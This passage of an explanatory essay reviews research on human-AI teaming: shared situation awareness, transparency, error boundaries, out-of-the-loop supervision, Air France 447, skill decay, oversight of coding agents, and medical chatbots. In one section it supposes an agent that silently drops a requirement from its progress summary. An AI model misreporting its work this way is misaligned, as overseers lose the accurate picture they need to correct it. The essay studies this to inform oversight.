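In Endsley's best-known method, researchers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and question the person about the situation at that moment. To cover the three levels, they might ask the dispatcher where ambulance 7 is, which crew won't reach its patient in time, and which district will have no cover in ten minutes. They then compare her answers with the simulation's record, so the result doesn't depend on how aware she feels. If they also query the agent's data, they can sort each shared fact into one of the four outcomes in the table above.

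Freezing a task to ask questions interrupts the work, and nobody can do it in a real emergency. It also tests what a person remembers with her screens blank, though in practice she may rely on looking things up. Supporters of the distributed account have reason to object to blanking the screens, because the screens are part of the system whose awareness they want to measure.

Another method is to disrupt the work and watch how the team responds. Researchers on a simulated drone task put "roadblocks" in a team's way, such as a cut communication channel or an unplanned target. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) defines team situation awareness as getting the right information from the right person in time to overcome the unexpected event. This measures the team's actions rather than each member's knowledge. But a team might overcome a roadblock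 by luck, or fail because it lacked skill rather than awareness.

Asking people how well their team understands the situation is an easy way to measure shared understanding, but probably a poor one. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* tested various combinations of people and AIs in a simulated emergency response, and people's sense of how well their team thought together did not predict how well it performed. Researchers agree even less on how to measure whether a person and an AI have similar models of the task and of each other. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, found it unclear how such models form between people and AIs and how to quantify them.

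### Telling a partner before she asks

Partners keep their pictures aligned the same way they maintain common ground, by exchanging information, confirming it and repairing errors. When the dispatcher hears that the bridge is closed, she can tell the agent without waiting for it to ask. Researchers call this *pushing* information, and asking for it *pulling*. The agent can repeat the closure back with its new route, as the pilots read back their speeds, so that she can catch a misunderstanding immediately. A status display can show which crews the agent plans to send where. If a crew still arrives at the bridge, the two need to correct whatever caused the error, or the next crew will go there too.

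Keeping a shared picture takes attention. If the agent announces every small change of route, the dispatcher is likely to miss the one that matters. To share the right information at the right time, each partner needs some idea of what the other is doing and already knows.

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir and Nathan McNeese studied how well an artificial partner could do this. Their final project report, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describes the task. A team of three flies a simulated drone in 40-minute missions and photographs a series of targets. Each member has a different role, and they communicate by text chat. For each target, the best sequence is:

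1. The navigator tells the pilot about the coming target, including any limits on speed and altitude.
2. The pilot and the photographer negotiate a speed and altitude that suit the camera.
3. The photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good enough, so that they can move on.

The researchers replaced the human pilot with a program that the US Air Force Research Laboratory had built on a computer model of human thinking. It had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could interpret misspelled and ungrammatical messages. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it scored 889. Human pilots in the experiment that followed averaged 767, but they had human partners. Cooke and colleagues still predicted that the program would do better by itself than as a member of a team. They expected it to send and request information at the wrong times, interrupt badly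 and give its partners little backup.

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared three kinds of team, with ten teams of each. The pilot was a program in the first kind, a person new to the task in the second, and an experienced member of the research staff in the third.

| Pilot | Overall mission performance | Efficiency in processing targets |
|---|---|---|
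| Program | About the same as with a novice | Lowest |
| Human novice | About the same as with the program | Higher than with the program |
| Experienced human | Best on measures other than the overall score | Highest |

Teams with the program as pilot scored about as well on their missions as teams of novices, but they handled each target less efficiently. With ten teams in each group, a simple test will detect a difference in averages only if it is nearly one standard deviation or larger, so there could still be a moderate gap in mission performance.

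In a 2017 analysis of the drone task, Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that teams with the synthetic pilot exchanged less information than all-human teams, which may help explain why they were less efficient. In both kinds of team, pushing information (sending it unasked) was more strongly associated with better performance than pulling it (asking for it). This is a correlation, and good teams may push more because they have time to spare. But pushing plausibly helps in this task, because a photographer who learns the altitude too late misses the picture.

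Current language models are far more capable than the program and would have little trouble with the chat itself, but they could still misjudge when a partner needs to know something. Artificial partners don't always hold a team back, though. In the emergency simulation in *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, mixed teams scored higher than all-human teams on both team situation awareness and the task. The results probably depend a great deal on how good the AI is at its own role and how much coordination the task requires.

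### Showing what the agent is trying to do

A display can tell the person what an agent is doing without either of them having to send a message. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed that such a display should reveal three things, which follow Endsley's levels:

| Level | What the display reveals | In the dispatch room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goals and actions | It is sending crew 4 to the station. |
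| 2 | Its reasoning | Crew 4 is the nearest free crew, and the patient's symptoms suggest a heart attack. |
| 3 | Its projections | It expects the crew to arrive in seven minutes and the eastern district to have no cover for half an hour. |

Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested this design in 2016. Participants managed a group of uncrewed vehicles, and an agent recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. Each participant did three blocks of eight missions. One block showed only the agent's basic plan, another added its reasoning, and the remaining block added both its reasoning and its projections. In three missions out of eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because of something outside its calculation, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence.

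Someone who always accepted the first choice would have been right in five of eight missions. As the display revealed more, participants chose better, trusted the agent more and found it easier to use, with no increase in workload or response times.

This is a better result than explanations achieved in the experiments on reviews and exam questions, perhaps because Mercado's participants knew the commander's intentions, which the agent's plan didn't take into account. Seeing what the agent had considered let them notice what it had left out. The experiment doesn't show whether people would catch other kinds of errors, such as a miscalculation from the right inputs.

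Chen's first transparency model covered only information passing from the agent to the person. A 2018 revision made the exchange two-way, so the agent also receives the person's goals, reasoning and expectations. Gao and colleagues welcome that change but think transparency alone is not enough, because a display helps only if the person and the agent share a model of the task for interpreting it.

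### Knowing where the AI fails

The participants in Rieger's experiments did better because the researchers had told them where the AI was weak. Users usually have to find this out for themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong the AI's *error boundary*. People often learn it imperfectly. They may waste effort checking good answers because they expect mistakes on too many kinds of case, or accept bad answers because they expect mistakes on too few.

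To study this, the researchers built a game about a factory line. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes go by, and an AI called Marvin recommends whether to label each one defective. The player can accept the recommendation or press a button that always gives the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and pressing the button earns nothing. The true labels look random to the player, so she can learn when to trust Marvin but not how to judge the objects herself.

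In one version, Marvin was always wrong about small circles and right about everything else. One player lost money on a small red circle and learned to check small red circles. She then wrongly trusted Marvin on several small blue circles before she learned to check those too. After one more mistake, she worked out that colour didn't matter. She made most of her errors in the first 45 rounds and hardly any later.

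Players did better when one simple rule described Marvin's errors than when it took two, and when Marvin failed on every case of a certain kind rather than on only some. They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. Learning may look a little easier than it was, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, and some of those excluded may have been trying.

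An AI whose mistakes follow a simple pattern can be a better partner than one that makes slightly fewer mistakes. This finding comes from a game that favors it, since players learn the right answer at once and can always get it with a click. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports that, in an online game people played with an AI, players who won more often had better estimates of the AI's abilities. Good estimates may have helped them win, or winning may have given them more chances to see what the AI could do.

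### When a better AI makes the pair worse

An update to an AI can make what a person has learned about it wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She still trusts it for those patients, so she may make worse decisions than before.

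The payments in the factory game show how large the effect can be. Suppose Marvin, the AI, gets 80 objects in 100 right, and a player has learned which 20 to check. She earns 80 × 4 cents, or $3.20. An update then raises Marvin's score to 85, but 10 of its 15 errors are on objects she has learned not to check. If she carries on as before, she accepts 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones and earns $2.80 − $1.60 = $1.20. She earns $2 less than before the update, although Marvin makes five fewer mistakes. If all 15 errors had been among the 20 objects she already checked, she would still have earned $3.20, and could have earned $3.40 by noticing which five she no longer needed to check.

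The researchers ran this comparison with online workers over 150 rounds. After round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Workers did better when the update introduced no new kinds of error. When it did, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, and their results settled once they had learned the new pattern. They could relearn quickly because they saw the right answer after every object, whereas a doctor might wait weeks for each outcome.

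Bansal and colleagues call an update *compatible* to the extent that it keeps the old version's right answers:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In the invented example above, the old version got 80 right and the new one still gets 70 of those right, so compatibility is 87.5%. To see how compatible ordinary updates are, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, for each of three kinds of prediction. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.50.

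| Prediction | Old model | New model | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a convicted person reoffend? | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |

The new model, trained on 5,000 examples instead of 200, was better every time, but when predicting deaths in hospital it got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. When the models were small neural networks, the new one kept between 53% and 76% of the old one's correct answers. This is an extreme increase in training data, so updates to a mature product may keep more of the old answers.

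Training normally ignores the old version. Bansal and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty for new mistakes:

new loss = *L* + λ × *D*

*L* is the usual penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. *D* equals *L* on the examples the old model got right and is zero on the rest. λ sets the weight of *D*, so with λ = 1, a mistake on an example the old model got right counts double. Raising λ makes the new model more compatible. In the researchers' tests, accuracy fell only slightly at first, then more as compatibility approached its maximum.

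A developer with thousands of users can't know what each has learned about the model, so avoiding new errors in general is a reasonable substitute. But if the old model did well on one group of patients by chance, a doctor may be better off with a more accurate model and a clear warning about what has changed. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Developers could include these descriptions with each update if someone has tested the new version on those groups.

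### When the work lasts for months

The factory game has one fixed goal, but in a project that runs for months the goal may change, and people and AI agents often work at different times. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) studied how teams keep a shared picture in these conditions. They followed a small scientific team and a machine-learning team for several months each, and also examined their own use of a shared workspace of files that people and agents could read.

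The scientists had an agent ask them structured questions, one at a time, before it wrote any analysis code. Once, three team members gave three different answers to the same question, revealing a disagreement they hadn't noticed while working together. They settled it through discussion, but much of that discussion took place around the screen and never entered the agent's instructions, so the agent's picture of the situation fell behind theirs.

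Members of the machine-learning team reconciled their views of the situation at regular meetings, but their views diverged again between meetings. Some said agents made the divergence worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

In the researchers' own workspace, the written goals were often out of date because people had changed their minds in meetings. Agents consulted those goals first, so an agent could follow them faithfully and still do the wrong work. The workspace also held transcripts of the meetings, but there were 186 of them, and nobody could easily tell which parts an agent was using.

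Adding documentation doesn't necessarily help. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and others, which found that files describing a project to an agent raised the cost of running the agent and did not generally improve its success. The files don't show whether a goal still holds, whether a later decision has replaced it, or whether everyone accepts it. Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which partners build a shared basis for their work, act on it, diverge in their understanding and rebuild the shared basis. They suggest rebuilding it before steps that rely on a possibly outdated file and would be hard to undo, such as handing work to somebody else.

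These are small studies of software-based office work, and in one of them the researchers studied themselves. Nobody has yet tested whether following the cycle improves results. The studies do fit the ambulance example, because if a goal file is out of date but both the person and the agent treat it as current, comparing notes won't reveal the error.

The theory of team situation awareness assumes that partners who keep exchanging information will come closer to a shared picture. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether this holds for agents that can change their plans midway and write convincing explanations whose basis is hard to check. The agent may also change between sessions, when its developer updates the model or when its memory, tools or instructions change. A doctor whose classifier is updated has to relearn one pattern of errors, but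 an agent's user may have to do so repeatedly without knowing that anything has changed.

They argue that exchanging updates can then make matters worse. Suppose an agent drops a requirement it couldn't meet and leaves this out of its progress summary. Its user approves the summary, and the approval goes into the project's records. The next session starts from those records, and the missing requirement now looks like her decision. She and the agent agree completely about the state of the project, because everything she knows about it came from the agent.

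Lou and colleagues give no data for their argument, so how often this happens is unknown. The argument supports independent checks more strongly than it supports more frequent summaries. The user in the example could compare the finished work with her original request, which the agent didn't write. That takes time, and it gets harder the longer she has only been watching, because people who supervise for long periods tend to lose track of the process.

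## What happens to a person who only supervises?

A person who only supervises tends to lose track of the process, until she no longer follows it well enough to take over. Researchers call this being out of the loop. Suppose the dispatcher's agent now assigns the ambulances itself, and she steps in only if it fails. She has fewer decisions to make, so she looks at the map less often and still thinks the eastern district has two free crews when both left an hour ago. Then the agent stops working just as calls come in about a motorway crash. She has to find out where everyone is before she can send anybody, so she starts late, and her first choices may rest on old information.

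In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley lists several causes. People watch a system less closely once they trust it. Automation also changes the feedback they get, so the dispatcher may no longer hear how tired a crew sounds when it takes a job. And people process information passively when they only watch, whereas they use it when they have to make a decision. Endsley calls the result the automation conundrum. According to *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), the more reliable a system becomes, the less its supervisors know about the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over.

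### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly with industrial plants in mind. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

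Taking over from the automation is the hardest part of the job, because something unusual has probably gone wrong. The operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice because of the automation. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge warns that a skilled operator who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. When the output swings, he will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his adjustments.

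A supervisor who has to take over also needs time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but a supervisor responding to an alarm doesn't get that time.

Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, and somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

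A company may install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* extends her point to current AI, arguing that a strong language model's mistakes are harder to recognise than the obvious ones a weak model makes.

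Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience of trouble. Air traffic controllers still use her argument. *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from their international federation, IFATCA, builds on it in response to pressure to turn controllers into monitors.

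### Better on ordinary days, worse after a breakdown

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system and varied how much control each person kept. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. People's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined this experiment with 17 others in a 2014 meta-analysis. All 18 compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions and calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a measure rises at every step towards more automation, −1 if it falls at every step, and 0 if there is no trend.

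| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, people performed better on routine work but worse after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the score was −0.84 for both performance after the breakdown and situation awareness. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

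The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In experiments that included this change, τ for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure appears to rest on only two experiments. τ also measures how consistent a trend is, not its size. A hospital deciding whether to automate would need to know how much worse its staff perform after a failure, and how often failures happen.

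Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. But Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, put licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse than with less automation.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the failure in this experiment was a valve that didn't close. The software that helped the crews follow procedures kept working, so it could help them deal with the valve. They also objected that the experiment may have had too few crews, and that the crews were asked which readings were important rather than what the readings were. The crews' own ratings did show the out-of-the-loop problem worsening with more automation.

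The objection about the valve rightly separates two kinds of failure. An assistant that keeps working when the plant breaks down may be exactly what a crew needs, but the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the assistant itself. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds for professionals in complex jobs.

Cars that drive themselves part of the time make ordinary people supervisors. With partial automation, the driver has to keep watching the road. At the next level, the driver may do something else as long as they can take over when the car asks. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 miles an hour and asked them to take back control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres. A car that allowed only the average time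 would therefore give some drivers too little.

Evidence about drivers who are supposed to keep watching the road is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when partial automation was on, and studies also disagreed about whether it changed drivers' mental workload.

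### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the July 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was on his rest break, leaving two co-pilots to fly the aircraft by hand at 35,000 feet.

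| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 11 seconds | The other says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea. |

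In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The co-pilot at the controls mostly kept raising the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. When the captain came back, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning.

This closely fits Bainbridge's argument about practice. Pilots got very little stall training when they qualified on an aircraft type and none in their refresher courses. The co-pilot in the left seat had flown 204 hours in the previous six months but made only nine landings. An internal Air France safety report found that the flying skills of some long-haul pilots were sometimes poor.

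The accident fits the idea of an outdated picture of the situation less well, because the co-pilots had been following the flight. They had discussed the turbulence ahead, warned the cabin crew, changed course slightly and reduced speed. But they had no explanation for why the autopilot had disconnected, and none of the messages on their screens identified the airspeed problem. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thinks may have contributed to the pilot's apparent fear that the aircraft was going too fast.

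The warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds became too low for the computers to accept. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose.

Other crews that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also failed to use the emergency manoeuvre, and some had dismissed the stall warning as false, but they did not lose control as this crew did. Lack of practice probably made the accident more likely, but we can't tell from one accident how much it contributed compared with the displays, the warning and the crew's poor coordination.

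### Fading skill

Losing track of a situation and losing a skill are separate problems. A dispatcher who has lost track can catch up in minutes if she is still good at dispatching, but a doctor whose skills have declined may do worse even when she pays full attention.

The best-known recent evidence that people lose skill when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out possible polyps. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the AI. The researchers looked at examinations done *without* AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after, and compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

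| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6.0-point fall in examinations without AI has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

It is less certain that the doctors lost skill. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas less often than before it arrived, so something else may have changed, or the AI may have only partly made up for what the doctors had lost. Three months is also a short time for a skill built over thousands of examinations to decay. The doctors may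 instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI to point things out, which they could presumably unlearn faster. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then test them all without it.

In the long run, people who never acquire the skill are a bigger problem. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose knowledge the next generation would not have. Something similar is already happening in programming. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that people who build applications entirely by talking to an AI may be unable to review the code. It recommends secure default settings and automatic checks before anyone publishes such an application.

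### Supervising a software agent

A person using an agent that writes software can check both the code and the actions the agent takes while writing it, such as running a command or opening a file. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than other developers. Knowing the risks evidently isn't enough to make people check, although developers who use agents heavily may hear about more incidents. Most said agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally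 demanding. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Usage records show a similar pattern without relying on memory. Anthropic published an analysis of its coding agent Claude Code in February 2026. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users did so in more than 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between two user messages), compared with 5% for new users.

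Those figures could mean that experienced users have learned when to step in. But some of the extra interruptions probably just replace refusals, because a user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user who has switched approvals off has to interrupt it. The analysis also doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval is the default setting, so some users may only be changing it to suit their preferences.

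Long unattended runs were still rare then. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a summary of the same analysis. Only the longest turns, around one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Agents have improved a great deal since, so today's runs are probably longer.

Supervision also includes work before and during a run. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. How closely people supervise varies with the pressure they are under. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed reviewed changes step by step, and one interviewee described almost abandoning review near a deadline.

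Researchers know less about how well users understand the work they end up with. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. The survey measured worry rather than understanding, which researchers could test directly by asking users to explain or repair code that an agent wrote for them. Wu and colleagues note that the developers in Dhanorkar and Passi's study found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

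### Is it enough to review the exceptions?

One reply to these concerns is that an agent can do routine work alone and call a person when something is risky or unusual, so nobody needs to watch it continuously. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that people review badly when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure.

An example with invented numbers shows when it helps to filter the steps a supervisor reviews. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, one of them harmful. A user who must approve every step looks closely at 30% of them, and recognises the harmful step 80% of the time when she looks closely at it. She therefore stops it in 24% of runs. Now suppose a filter sends her only ten steps, and she looks closely at all of them. If the filter includes the harmful step 60% of the time, she stops it in 48% of runs. As long as she recognises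 harm equally well in both cases, the filter helps if it includes the harmful step more than 30% of the time. But she may recognise harm less often when she has seen only ten steps of the project. If her recognition rate falls to 40%, she again stops the harmful step in only 24% of runs.

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky supports having people handle only the exceptions, since sending them only the uncertain statements worked better than using the AI alone. But people could check each statement without knowing about the ones they hadn't seen. In a long project, a step may be wrong because of a choice the agent made an hour earlier. The pilots of Air France 447 were also handling an exception, since the autopilot flew the plane until it no longer could and then they had to take over.

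A software agent has one advantage over an aircraft in that it can usually stop and wait. Bainbridge's advice to shut down automatically where this causes little disruption applies well here, because a pause gives the user time to rebuild her understanding of what is happening, provided the agent pauses before doing something she can't undo. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were about limiting the agents' actions or making them visible or reversible.

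Regular check-ins would also catch errors that no filter flags. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users wanted check-ins at key milestones, and 2 wanted to hear from the agent only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier research in which users preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because one early mistake can force a complete restart.

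*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends quick review for routine changes and closer review for sensitive ones, such as changes to how users log in. It says researchers still need to find out whether developers will get around such rules, and how years of working with AI affect their ability to review code. Pauses and filters don't provide practice, so Bainbridge's suggestion of a period of manual control in each shift may still be useful. A developer could do the equivalent by writing some of the code herself, though this would take some of the time the agent saves.

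## What changes when the AI partner works through conversation?

A chatbot usually has only the information about a case that its user provides. The mammography software received the image and the fact-checking AI received the statement, so neither relied on the person it was helping for input. In a conversation, the person decides what to tell the AI, the AI asks for more information or guesses, and each can question the other's reasoning. The pair has many chances to clear up misunderstandings, but facts can also be lost at every step.

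Conversation also changes what the AI can contribute. In terms of the formal model of overlap, a chatbot has no facts about the case that the user lacks, because she supplied them all. It adds general knowledge of what such facts mean. If she leaves something out because she thinks it doesn't matter, the AI will reason from the same incomplete picture, and she may take its agreement as confirmation.

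### A consultation, step by step

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, follow an invented patient who writes that he is throwing up and that it may be food poisoning. He has kept little down since the night before, and he is thirsty and tired. He also has diabetes, which he calls a "sugar problem", and he skipped his insulin injection because he wasn't eating. His breathing is odd, his belly hurts, and he plans to go to sleep. Together these facts suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. He needs urgent care, but the facts come out one at a time and can get lost at several points:

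| Point in the consultation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The patient decides what matters | He blames something he ate, so he doesn't mention diabetes. |
| He puts it into words | "Sugar problem" is vaguer than "diabetes treated with insulin". |
| The AI interprets the message | It adopts his guess about food poisoning. |
| The AI either asks or advises | It suggests rest and bland food before it knows about the insulin. |
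| He reads the reply | He stops at the home remedies and misses the questions below them. |
| He acts on it | He goes to sleep without telling anyone about his breathing. |
| A clinician takes over | There is no summary, so he has to remember to mention the skipped injection. |

In July 2026 Hua and colleagues gave the opening message to ChatGPT. The reply listed possible causes, recommended small sips of fluid and foods such as toast and rice, and described warning signs. It asked questions only at the end, in four sets, and a sick person might not read far enough to reach the one about major medical conditions.

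They then tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on this case and three others, with and without a short instruction to ask about urgent matters before giving advice. That made 12 conversations under each condition:

| Out of 12 conversations | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 | 0 |
| First reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 | 12 |
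| Conversation contained a summary for a clinician | 0 | 10 |

All three models had the medical knowledge, since they recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped injection. But without the instruction, none had asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply.

In these conversations the patient revealed the facts at set points, whatever the model asked. Hua and colleagues therefore ran the vomiting case again with a simulated patient who answered only the questions he was asked. Before he mentioned the skipped injection himself, his diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. The instruction made the models ask questions before advising, but it didn't reliably make them ask one that would reveal the diabetes.

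Four invented cases can't show how often this happens to real patients, and the researchers didn't test whether a nurse on a telephone line would have done better. But a larger test, *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), points the same way. It compared 11 models on exchanges reconstructed from medical dialogues and similar sources. When the right step was to ask for more information, models given a short prompt about the task did so only 33.5% of the time.

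### Models that do better without their users

The best-known evidence that conversations lose information comes from Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, who published a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave members of the public medical scenarios written by doctors, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) gives the number of participants as 1,298 and the results as follows:

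| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using chatbots did no better than the control group. The models alone did far better than these users at naming the condition. Their lead was much smaller in deciding where to seek care, because they were often wrong about that too and could choose the wrong place even after naming the condition correctly.

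The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. People often gave incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain. One reported the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told that person to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that replies often mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart.

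The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But part of the difficulty is that users may not know which facts are relevant. Participants were also acting out a scenario. A real patient can notice new symptoms when a chatbot asks about them, but may also be frightened or in pain.

Doctors know which facts matter, so they should lose less. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested this in late 2023 with 50 American physicians. Each had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. For each case they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing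 which group each doctor was in.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, its median score was 92%.

Missing facts can't easily explain this result, since the doctors had the whole case in writing and could have given it all to the model. They may have prompted it badly, held on to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. The comparison also favoured the model because the researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the doctors had no training. I would also expect a marking scheme that awards points for each relevant finding to suit a fast and thorough writer better than a doctor with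 about ten minutes per case.

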